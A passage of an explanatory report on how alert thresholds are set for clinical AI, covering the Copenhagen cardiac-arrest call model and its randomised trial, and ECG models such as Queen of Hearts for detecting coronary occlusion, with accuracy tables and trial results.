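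An earlier version also used background sounds, such as the gasping known as agonal breathing. Passing buses and scraping chairs triggered alerts, so the developers limited the model to words. That reduced false alerts but removed a useful sign. Agonal breathing occurs in 30% to 60% of arrests, and callers often describe it as normal breathing. It is the most frequently mentioned barrier to recognition in studies, according to ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), an evidence summary from the international resuscitation committee.

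### Why a low threshold makes sense here

The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by about 10% for each minute without compressions or a shock. If the dispatcher misses the arrest, the patient may get neither until the ambulance arrives.

A false alert does much less harm than a missed arrest. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) reports that dispatchers who saw an alert were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If they still suspected an arrest, they would send an ambulance and a doctor and start giving instructions for chest compressions.

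Unnecessary chest compressions seem to do little harm. In *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024) reviewed five studies covering 1,031 people and found nine with injuries and no deaths that the studies attributed to the compressions. They rate this evidence as very low certainty, partly because some patients never went to hospital, where staff might have found a broken rib. A false alarm may do more harm by taking up an ambulance and a doctor that another patient needs.

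The developers therefore favoured sensitivity, while trying to limit false alerts so that dispatchers would still trust the system. But Zicari and colleagues, whose group included two of the project's leaders, found no justification for the exact balance the developers chose. A lower threshold should produce more alerts and also earlier ones, because evidence accumulates during the call.

### The model's accuracy compared with dispatchers'

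*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with dispatchers on recordings from 2014, which included 918 arrests in 108,607 calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared them again during the randomised trial, on live calls that included 1,110 arrests in 169,049.

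| | Model, 2014 | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, 2018–19 | Dispatchers, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| PPV | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model performed almost as well on live calls as on recordings. In the recordings, it recognised arrests after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers.

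The 2014 sensitivity may overstate the model's ability, because the model analysed the dispatcher's words as well as the caller's and gave its result at the end of the recording. A dispatcher who suspects an arrest asks different questions and starts giving instructions for compressions, and those words could raise the score. This resembles the first Epic model's use of antibiotic orders. The model flagged 655 of the 665 arrests that dispatchers recognised, but only 117 of the 253 they missed (46%). Part of that gap must also be because some arrests are harder for anyone to recognise. The shorter recognition time shows that the model often did not need the dispatcher's conclusion.

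For a dispatcher working with the model, the 117 calls matter more than the overall sensitivity. If dispatchers had acted on every correct alert and still recognised the ten arrests that the model missed, their combined sensitivity would have been 85%.

### What happened when dispatchers saw the alerts

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a possible arrest, the software randomly either showed the alert or suppressed it. Blomberg and colleagues then checked the calls against the national arrest registry. They excluded false alerts, calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, and some other calls, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

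| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The model had flagged all 654 arrests, because the trial included only calls it flagged. Dispatchers missed 54 of them, including 22 for which the alert was on their screen.

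The trial also provides a rough estimate of how many false alarms dispatchers would have handled if they had acted on every alert. Recognising those 54 arrests would have meant acting on 4,283 false alerts, or 79 for each extra arrest. Dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two thirds of the false alerts, presumably because many of these patients were seriously ill. Only 1,519 would have received a bigger response than they did, or 28 for each extra arrest. This would have raised the number of emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%.

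At the injury rate Williamson and colleagues found, giving compressions to all 79 people would injure fewer than one. Many emergency services would probably accept that risk if ambulances were available. Asking only the two questions would be a much smaller burden, so the threshold does not look too low for an alert that only prompts those questions.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

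Dispatchers recognised most of the flagged arrests without an alert. They missed 22.5% of all arrests during the trial, but only 9.5% of those that the model flagged without showing them an alert. At that rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group without alerts. The software showed 2,581 alerts in that group, so only about one in 85 concerned an arrest in the trial that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. A PPV of 18% therefore greatly overstates how often an alert gave dispatchers information they needed.

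**The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.** Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a 10-point improvement, based on the earlier gap between the model and dispatchers. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests without alerts, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. By a standard calculation, the trial had about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect if alerts halved missed arrests, and a one-in-five chance if they prevented a quarter of them.

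The observed gain of 2.6 points would mean that the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 7 points, so the alerts may have done nothing or may have prevented more than half of the misses. The lack of a significant improvement is therefore only weak evidence that the alerts had no effect.

**The alerts usually came early enough, but they hardly sped up dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest.** On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the software suppressed the alert, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. These are averages, and some alerts must have come too late to help.

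The instructions may explain part of this. According to the trial paper, dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance immediately, whereas Zicari and colleagues describe repeated questions about consciousness and breathing. Asking those questions and waiting for a frightened caller to check could easily take 20 seconds.

Dispatchers may also have asked the wrong questions. Among the 117 arrests in the 2014 recordings that only the model recognised, they had asked about consciousness in 87% of calls and about breathing in 93%. Repeating a question is unlikely to help if the caller mistakes gasping for breathing. Some dispatch centres ask the caller to put a hand on the patient's belly or to count breaths. ILCOR describes one protocol in which recognition rose from 72% to 81% after changes that included counting breaths. An alert that prompts dispatchers to try one of these checks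 might help more than one that prompts them to repeat their questions.

**Dispatchers may not have trusted the alerts.** *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that again included the project's leaders, suggests that false alerts reduced trust, and that dispatchers could not judge an alert because it came without an explanation or a confidence level. This is plausible, since students in the laboratory answered unreliable alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Fatigue from the number of alerts is less likely, because the 2,581 alerts amount to about 40 per dispatcher in 16 months.

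The trial's results don't show whether dispatchers overlooked the 22 alerts or considered and rejected them, which could be determined at Johns Hopkins because dismissals were recorded. Some of the 22 may not have been mistakes by the dispatcher. Zicari and colleagues report that some patients collapsed during the call, and that others went into arrest after the model's alert but before the ambulance arrived. A dispatcher who heard that such a patient was awake could reasonably have dismissed the alert.

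**Training was brief.** The lead researcher presented the system at four one-hour staff meetings and was available for questions during a pilot month. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training, but nobody has tested whether that would have changed the result. Because each dispatcher received so few alerts, dispatchers would probably learn more by practicing on recorded calls than by waiting for live ones.

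**Dispatchers may have learned from the alerts.** The same people handled calls with and without visible alerts. A dispatcher who learned to recognise a pattern from an alert might later recognise it unaided, and that call would count as a success for the group without alerts. Dispatchers' overall sensitivity was five percentage points higher during the trial than in 2014, which is consistent with such learning, but much else could have changed in four years.

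The best supported of these explanations are the small number of arrests left to find and the trial's limited power, because both follow from the trial's figures. Mistrust and poor training might explain why dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite an alert, but even perfect compliance with the alerts would have produced only a modest gain.

### Effects the trial did not measure

Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts after randomisation, so they left out the effect of false alarms, which is also needed to set a threshold. They had more than 2,000 false alerts in each group and could have compared how often dispatchers sent the full response. The difference would have shown how many unnecessary ambulances the alerts actually caused, rather than how many they would have caused if dispatchers had followed every alert.

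The trial did not measure survival either. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required several centres or about eight years in Copenhagen. If about 10% of patients survive and each minute of delay cuts a patient's chance of survival by a tenth, recognising an arrest 20 seconds sooner would save roughly one patient in 300. Recognising an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed should help that patient much more, but happens far less often. A trial that randomised whole dispatch centres could measure survival and would prevent dispatchers from applying what they learned from alerts to calls in the control group.

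Faster recognition helps only if compressions follow. In the trial, the average dispatcher took about 50 seconds after recognising an arrest to start the instructions, more than twice the alert's 20-second lead. Byrsell estimates that starting compressions within 90 seconds in Sweden would have saved 73 more lives, compared with 25 for recognition within 60 seconds.

Dispatch centres can shorten both delays without AI. After Swedish dispatchers received a new protocol and training, they recognised 92% of recognisable arrests, up from 85%, and callers gave compressions in 75% of cases, up from 61%. The median time to first compressions fell from 240 to 200 seconds, although ambulances set off 22 seconds later. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the results suggest that a dispatch centre should improve its questions and instructions before putting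 much effort into adjusting an alert threshold.

### Other languages and countries

Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results were published. Auditors reviewed calls from the trial period (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, *When the machine is wrong*, 2023). They found a language barrier in 23% of the arrests the model missed. In 28% the caller had said the patient was breathing normally, and in 31% the caller described a completely different condition.

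The model was trained only on Danish calls, although some dispatchers also speak English or German. The same threshold can therefore miss a larger share of cardiac arrests when callers speak little Danish. Lowering the threshold for these calls would help only if the software transcribed enough of the callers' words to produce a meaningful score. Until it does, dispatchers should not be reassured by the absence of an alert, particularly on these calls.

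A Swedish version of the model shows how much the benefit depends on the local dispatchers. Byrsell and colleagues tested it on recordings of 851 arrests. The model recognised 86% of them, in a median of 72 seconds, and dispatchers recognised 84%, in a median of 94 seconds. The model found 52 arrests that dispatchers missed, and dispatchers found 38 that the model missed. Together they could have reached 90%, a gain of six points over dispatchers alone, compared with 13 in the Copenhagen recordings. Like the first Copenhagen study, this one could not measure how dispatchers would respond to an alert.

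French researchers in Rennes have tried using the sound of the caller's voice instead of the words. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.75 on 820 calls, and they suggest adding voice features to other systems rather than using those features alone. Corti, the developer, has also announced a deployment in Wales in *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales*.

Randomised evidence has grown little since 2021. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found two randomised trials, and only the Copenhagen trial concerned cardiac arrest. In the other, by Spangler and colleagues, a model helped dispatchers decide which patient should get an ambulance first when there were too few ambulances. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with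 the model and 62.5% without it, though Lee and colleagues judge the trial to be at high risk of bias. These dispatchers were choosing between patients who were already waiting, so they could use the model's advice without having to recognise an emergency within seconds.

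## AI reading of electrocardiograms for heart attacks

When someone has chest pain, ambulance or hospital staff record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If it suggests that a clot has blocked a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle, the hospital calls its catheter laboratory team at once, day or night. A cardiologist passes a thin tube through an artery in the wrist or groin to the heart, takes X-rays of the coronary arteries (an angiogram) and usually reopens the blocked one with a balloon. Heart muscle beyond the blockage starts to die within the first hour, so missing a blockage can lead to heart damage or death.

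A false activation also does more harm than most false alerts. The patient has an invasive procedure with a small risk of bleeding or stroke, and the team may be unavailable for someone else. A false alert at Kaiser often takes a remote nurse a few minutes to review the chart. Suppose a missed blockage were as bad as five false activations and as bad as 50 unnecessary bedside checks (both invented figures). Under the threshold-probability rule, the hospital should send someone to the bedside at a 2% risk of a blockage and call the laboratory team at 17%.

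Most patients whose blockage is missed have an angiogram later anyway, so what they lose is time.

### The ST-elevation rule is also a threshold

Doctors decide whom to send by looking at the ST segment, a short stretch of the tracing after each heartbeat's main spike. It often rises when an artery is blocked. The standard rule requires a rise of at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads, which are the ECG's different views of the heart. In chest leads V2 and V3, the threshold is 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men, because healthy younger men often have higher ST segments. A heart attack that meets the rule is a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction), and one that doesn't is an NSTEMI, for which guidelines generally recommend an angiogram within 24 hours.

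The rule misses many blocked arteries. Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion*, applied it to 2,263 hospital visits for suspected heart attacks. In 489 of these visits, the patient had an occlusive heart attack, caused by a blocked or nearly blocked artery that needs reopening urgently. The rule detected 159 of them, or 33%. It also produces false activations. Herman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors found no responsible artery, or another cause for the raised ST segment, in 15% to 25% of activations for suspected STEMI.

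### How Queen of Hearts got its threshold

Herman and colleagues tested Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the Slovak company Powerful Medical that reads the ECG alone and produces a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients. They then chose a threshold of 0.1106, which maximised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely a test's yes-or-no answers agree with the true diagnoses. They also chose a higher threshold, 0.5995, to match the specificity of the ST-elevation rule.

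| | Occlusive heart attacks found, of 489 | False positives, of 1,774 |
|---|---|---|
| ST-elevation rule | 159 | 41 |
| Model, threshold 0.5995 | 322 | 45 |
| Two ECG experts | 357 | 77 |
| Model, threshold 0.1106 | 394 | 111 |

The model at its higher threshold found twice as many cases as the rule, with almost the same number of false positives. Changing the rule's millimetre limits could not have achieved that.

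The lower threshold found 72 more cases than the higher one and added 66 false positives, a trade nearly any hospital would accept. But the Matthews coefficient, like the Youden index, implies a cost ratio between missed cases and false positives. At the model's operating point in these data, the ratio is about 1.4, so a missed case counts as only slightly worse than a false positive. The Youden index would have implied 3.6. A hospital that puts the ratio at five should use a threshold below 0.1106 for patients like these.

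The accuracy figures depend on what counts as a case. Herman and colleagues included arteries that still had some blood flow if doctors had reopened them urgently, so the label depends partly on what clinicians did, as it does for sepsis. The model's PPV was 78% under this definition, but 49% when they counted only arteries with little or no flow.

### Would the model have prevented false activations?

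The best-known comparison with standard triage appeared in October 2025. Researchers ran Queen of Hearts on the ECGs of 1,032 patients for whom three US heart centres had already called the catheter laboratory team. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, sensitivity on the first ECG rose from 71% with standard triage to 92% with the model, specificity rose from 29% to 81%, and false activations fell from 41.8% to 7.9%.

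The 7.9% is the share of all 1,032 patients whom the model wrongly flagged, and it is easy to misread as the false-positive rate. The model's specificity was 81%, so its false-positive rate was 19%, and it must have flagged about 82 of the 431 patients who did not have the heart attack.

The review points out that these gains are modelled, because the researchers applied the model afterwards and nobody acted on its results. Patient selection also favours the model. Everyone in the study had triggered an activation, so all 431 false activations counted against standard triage. The study doesn't include blocked arteries for which nobody called the team, so 92% is not the share of all blocked arteries that the model would detect.

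The hospital could prevent false activations only by letting the model cancel them, and the model would then cancel some true ones too. Two other studies allow the same calculation. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested Queen of Hearts on activations in Houston. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* tested a model trained for the same task on a larger US registry. Most of the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

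| | Three US centres | Houston | US registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1,032 | 304 | 2,523 |
| True cases | 601 | 186 | 2,076 |
| False activations the model would cancel | 349 | 86 | 106 |
| True cases it would cancel | 48 | 20 | 129 |
| False activations avoided per true case cancelled | 7.3 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

A hospital that considers a delayed case as bad as five false activations would let the model cancel activations at the three centres but not in the other two settings. In the registry, most activations were correct, so the model had few false ones to cancel. The registry column leaves out 314 patients who had a heart attack without an artery responsible for it. Even if the model had cancelled all their activations without harming them, the ratio would be only 3.3.

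A safer arrangement is for a high score to activate the team and a low score to prompt a second look. A doctor could repeat the ECG or examine the heart with ultrasound while the team is on its way.

### Ordinary patients with chest pain

*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on a much broader group of 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Only 467 of them (1.9%) had an occlusive heart attack, partly because ambulance crews take obvious cases straight to the catheter laboratory.

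The researchers used a later version of the model with a default threshold of 0.5. The company had recalibrated this version on more than 200,000 ECGs, according to Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026) in *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, so a score of 0.11 on the old scale isn't equivalent to 0.11 on the new one. Lindow and colleagues give results at many thresholds, and the last column below is calculated from them.

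| | Cases found, of 467 | False positives | PPV | Extra false positives per extra case, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-elevation rule | 107 | 504 | 17% | – |
| Model, above 0.50 | 243 | 237 | 51% | fewer false positives |
| Model, above 0.20 | 268 | 428 | 39% | 7.6 |
| Model, above 0.10 | 284 | 585 | 33% | 9.8 |
| Model, above 0.05 | 300 | 818 | 27% | 14.6 |

At the default threshold, the model found more than twice as many cases as the rule and produced less than half the false positives. The comparison is slightly unfair to current practice, because software applied the rule and no doctor checked the results. Most patients who met the rule but did not have a blocked artery did not get emergency treatment for a STEMI.

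A threshold of 0.50 looks reasonable for calling the catheter laboratory. Lowering it to 0.20 would add 7.6 false positives for each extra case found, which is too many for a hospital that considers a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm. The score also can't be read as a probability in this population, because only about 12% of patients who scored between 0.20 and 0.50 had an occlusive heart attack.

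A second, lower threshold could trigger a review by a cardiologist instead. Of the 638 patients who scored between 0.05 and 0.50, 57 had occlusive heart attacks, which works out to about 11 reviews for each heart attack. Over the 20 months of the study, that would have been roughly six extra reviews a month in each department.

The benefit depends on whether the cardiologist recognises the cases, which is hard from the ECG alone. Zimmerli and colleagues gave three interventional cardiologists 33 difficult ECGs, 13 of them from patients with an occlusive heart attack. The cardiologists found 8, 11 and 8 of the 13, with 6, 10 and 9 false positives respectively, and all three agreed on only 18 of the 33 ECGs. The AI model Queen of Hearts found all 13, with 8 false positives. The sample was small, and the cardiologists knew nothing else about the patients, whereas in practice a reviewer could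 talk to the patient and order another ECG.

Even at 0.05, the model missed 167 of the 467 cases, so a low score is not reassuring when the patient still looks unwell. Lindow and colleagues used only each patient's first ECG, and a blockage may show up later. *PMcardio‐Assisted ECG Interpretation in Non‐ST‐Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* describes a study by Carvalho and colleagues in which sensitivity was 58% on the first ECG and improved when staff repeated the test.

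Some false positives also do less harm than others. Of the 237 at the default threshold, 133 were patients who had a heart attack without a blocked artery. Many such patients need an angiogram within a day or so, and an activation would mainly make it happen sooner. The other 104 had no heart attack, so the procedure might have been unnecessary for them.

There was room to speed up care for the 243 patients whom the model correctly flagged. Only 21 of them had an angiogram within 90 minutes of the ECG, and the median wait was 2.8 hours. Three of the study's nine authors own shares in Powerful Medical, although the company did not fund the study or decide which patients had a blocked artery.

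### What regulators have authorised

Queen of Hearts already had a European CE mark as a class IIb medical device when the US study appeared. Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the FDA had authorised it through the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. The company describes the authorised product as detecting heart attacks "requiring urgent cardiologist review". Hospitals that use it to prompt such a review can set a lower threshold than they would for calling the catheter laboratory directly.

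### ARISE: faster treatment in Taiwan

ARISE, a Taiwanese trial, provided the first large randomised evidence in 2024 on whether AI alerts for STEMI speed up treatment. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, it covered 43,234 patients. Among those treated in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to balloon angioplasty was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 without.

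*AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports a positive predictive value of 89.5%, or one false alert for every eight or nine true ones. That is unusually high for a rare condition, so doctors had good reason to act on the alerts. The negative predictive value of 99.9%, which the review calls impressive, is a poor measure of missed cases. The treatment-time comparison included only 145 patients, 77 with alerts and 68 without. If these were all the trial's STEMI patients, a system that never raised an alert would have had a negative predictive value of 99.7%.

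The same review reports that the odds of cardiac death were 27% lower in the alert group (p = 0.029). With two groups of about equal size, those figures imply roughly 200 cardiac deaths in all and about 30 fewer with the alerts. The review suggests that more consistent treatment times contributed, but they can't explain much of the difference, because treating 77 people 14 minutes sooner could not have saved 30 of them. Chance may account for most of the difference, or the alerts may have helped patients in some other way. The review adds that the researchers did not analyse all patients in the groups they were randomised to, which may have favoured the alerts.

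### Trials since ARISE

In a study in Busan, South Korea, doctors saw an AI system's reading of the ECG on alternate days in 2024. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports that the system's sensitivity for STEMI was 96.7%, compared with 68.3% for doctors alone, but its specificity was 75.9%, compared with 84.5%. Part of the difference in both measures may only reflect a lower threshold for flagging STEMI.

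The largest trial involving Queen of Hearts, DIFOCCULT-3, included about 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish hospitals. It assigned cardiologists to one of two approaches, and each patient received the approach of the team on duty. One group relied on the usual division into STEMI and NSTEMI. The other looked for blocked arteries using their own judgement, the AI reading and a bedside ultrasound of the heart.

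*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reports on the 4,089 patients whose ECGs did not meet the ST-elevation rule. The new approach identified 63.7% of the blocked arteries in this group, while the guidelines' criteria for a high-risk NSTEMI identified 7.1%. By the published counts, it added about one false positive for every three extra cases, an excellent ratio for the catheter laboratory. That ratio is approximate, because the counts imply a specificity of 67% but the paper states 79.9%. Around 60% of the group had blocked arteries, far more than is usual in such patients, partly because the definition included some arteries that were still partly open.

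Powerful Medical (2025) describes the second group as the "AI-assisted arm" and says its patients had their arteries reopened up to five hours sooner and had better short-term outcomes. The trial can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of the ultrasound or of telling cardiologists to look for blockages. Its main outcome is deaths and readmissions within a year. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, gives September 2026 as the expected end of follow-up.

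A trial in Lugano, Switzerland, should isolate the AI's effect better. It is randomising 500 patients with suspected heart attacks but no clear STEMI to an ECG reading with or without the model, according to its entry on Syfrah (2025). The main outcome combines cardiovascular death within 30 days, how soon doctors treat blocked arteries and how much heart muscle the patient loses. With 500 patients, the trial will probably give better evidence on treatment times than on deaths. Results are due in 2027.

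### Warning doctors about a high risk of death

The second Taiwanese trial of 2024, published in *Nature Medicine*, tested a different kind of alert. The model used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of dying, and the system alerted the doctor only when that risk was high. The alert did not name a disease, so the doctor had to work out what was wrong.

The effect appeared in the high-risk group. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that 0.2% of high-risk patients died of cardiac causes when doctors received alerts, compared with 2.4% without alerts. That is about one fewer cardiac death for every 45 high-risk patients. Kaiser's estimate for its ward programme was fairly close, at one fewer death for every 26 alerted patients.

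Alerting doctors only about a small high-risk group might work because these patients have the most to lose from delay, so each correct alert can bring a larger benefit. Doctors who rarely see an alert may also take it more seriously, and they have time to examine the patient, order tests or move them to intensive care. ECGs are routine for many hospital patients, so an alert can also warn a doctor who ordered one for an unrelated reason and might not have suspected a serious heart problem.

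The size of the effect is still hard to believe, because it would mean that an alert prevented more than nine in ten cardiac deaths, even though alerts don't treat patients. In two hypothetical groups of 500 patients, the percentages would correspond to 1 and 12 deaths, so a few more or fewer deaths would change the result greatly. Doctors also sometimes disagree about whether a death was cardiac, so deaths from any cause are a safer measure. Several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system.

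A flagged patient may have survived because the doctor acted, so a false alert is hard to define here, as it is for any forecast of an outcome that treatment can prevent. Comparing deaths between randomised groups avoids this problem.

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia and both Taiwanese trials compared alerts at a single threshold with no alerts, so none of them can show that its threshold was the best one. A hospital could test a lower threshold by continuing to send alerts for everyone above the current one, randomising doctors to receive or not receive alerts for patients just below it, and comparing deaths between the two groups of patients.
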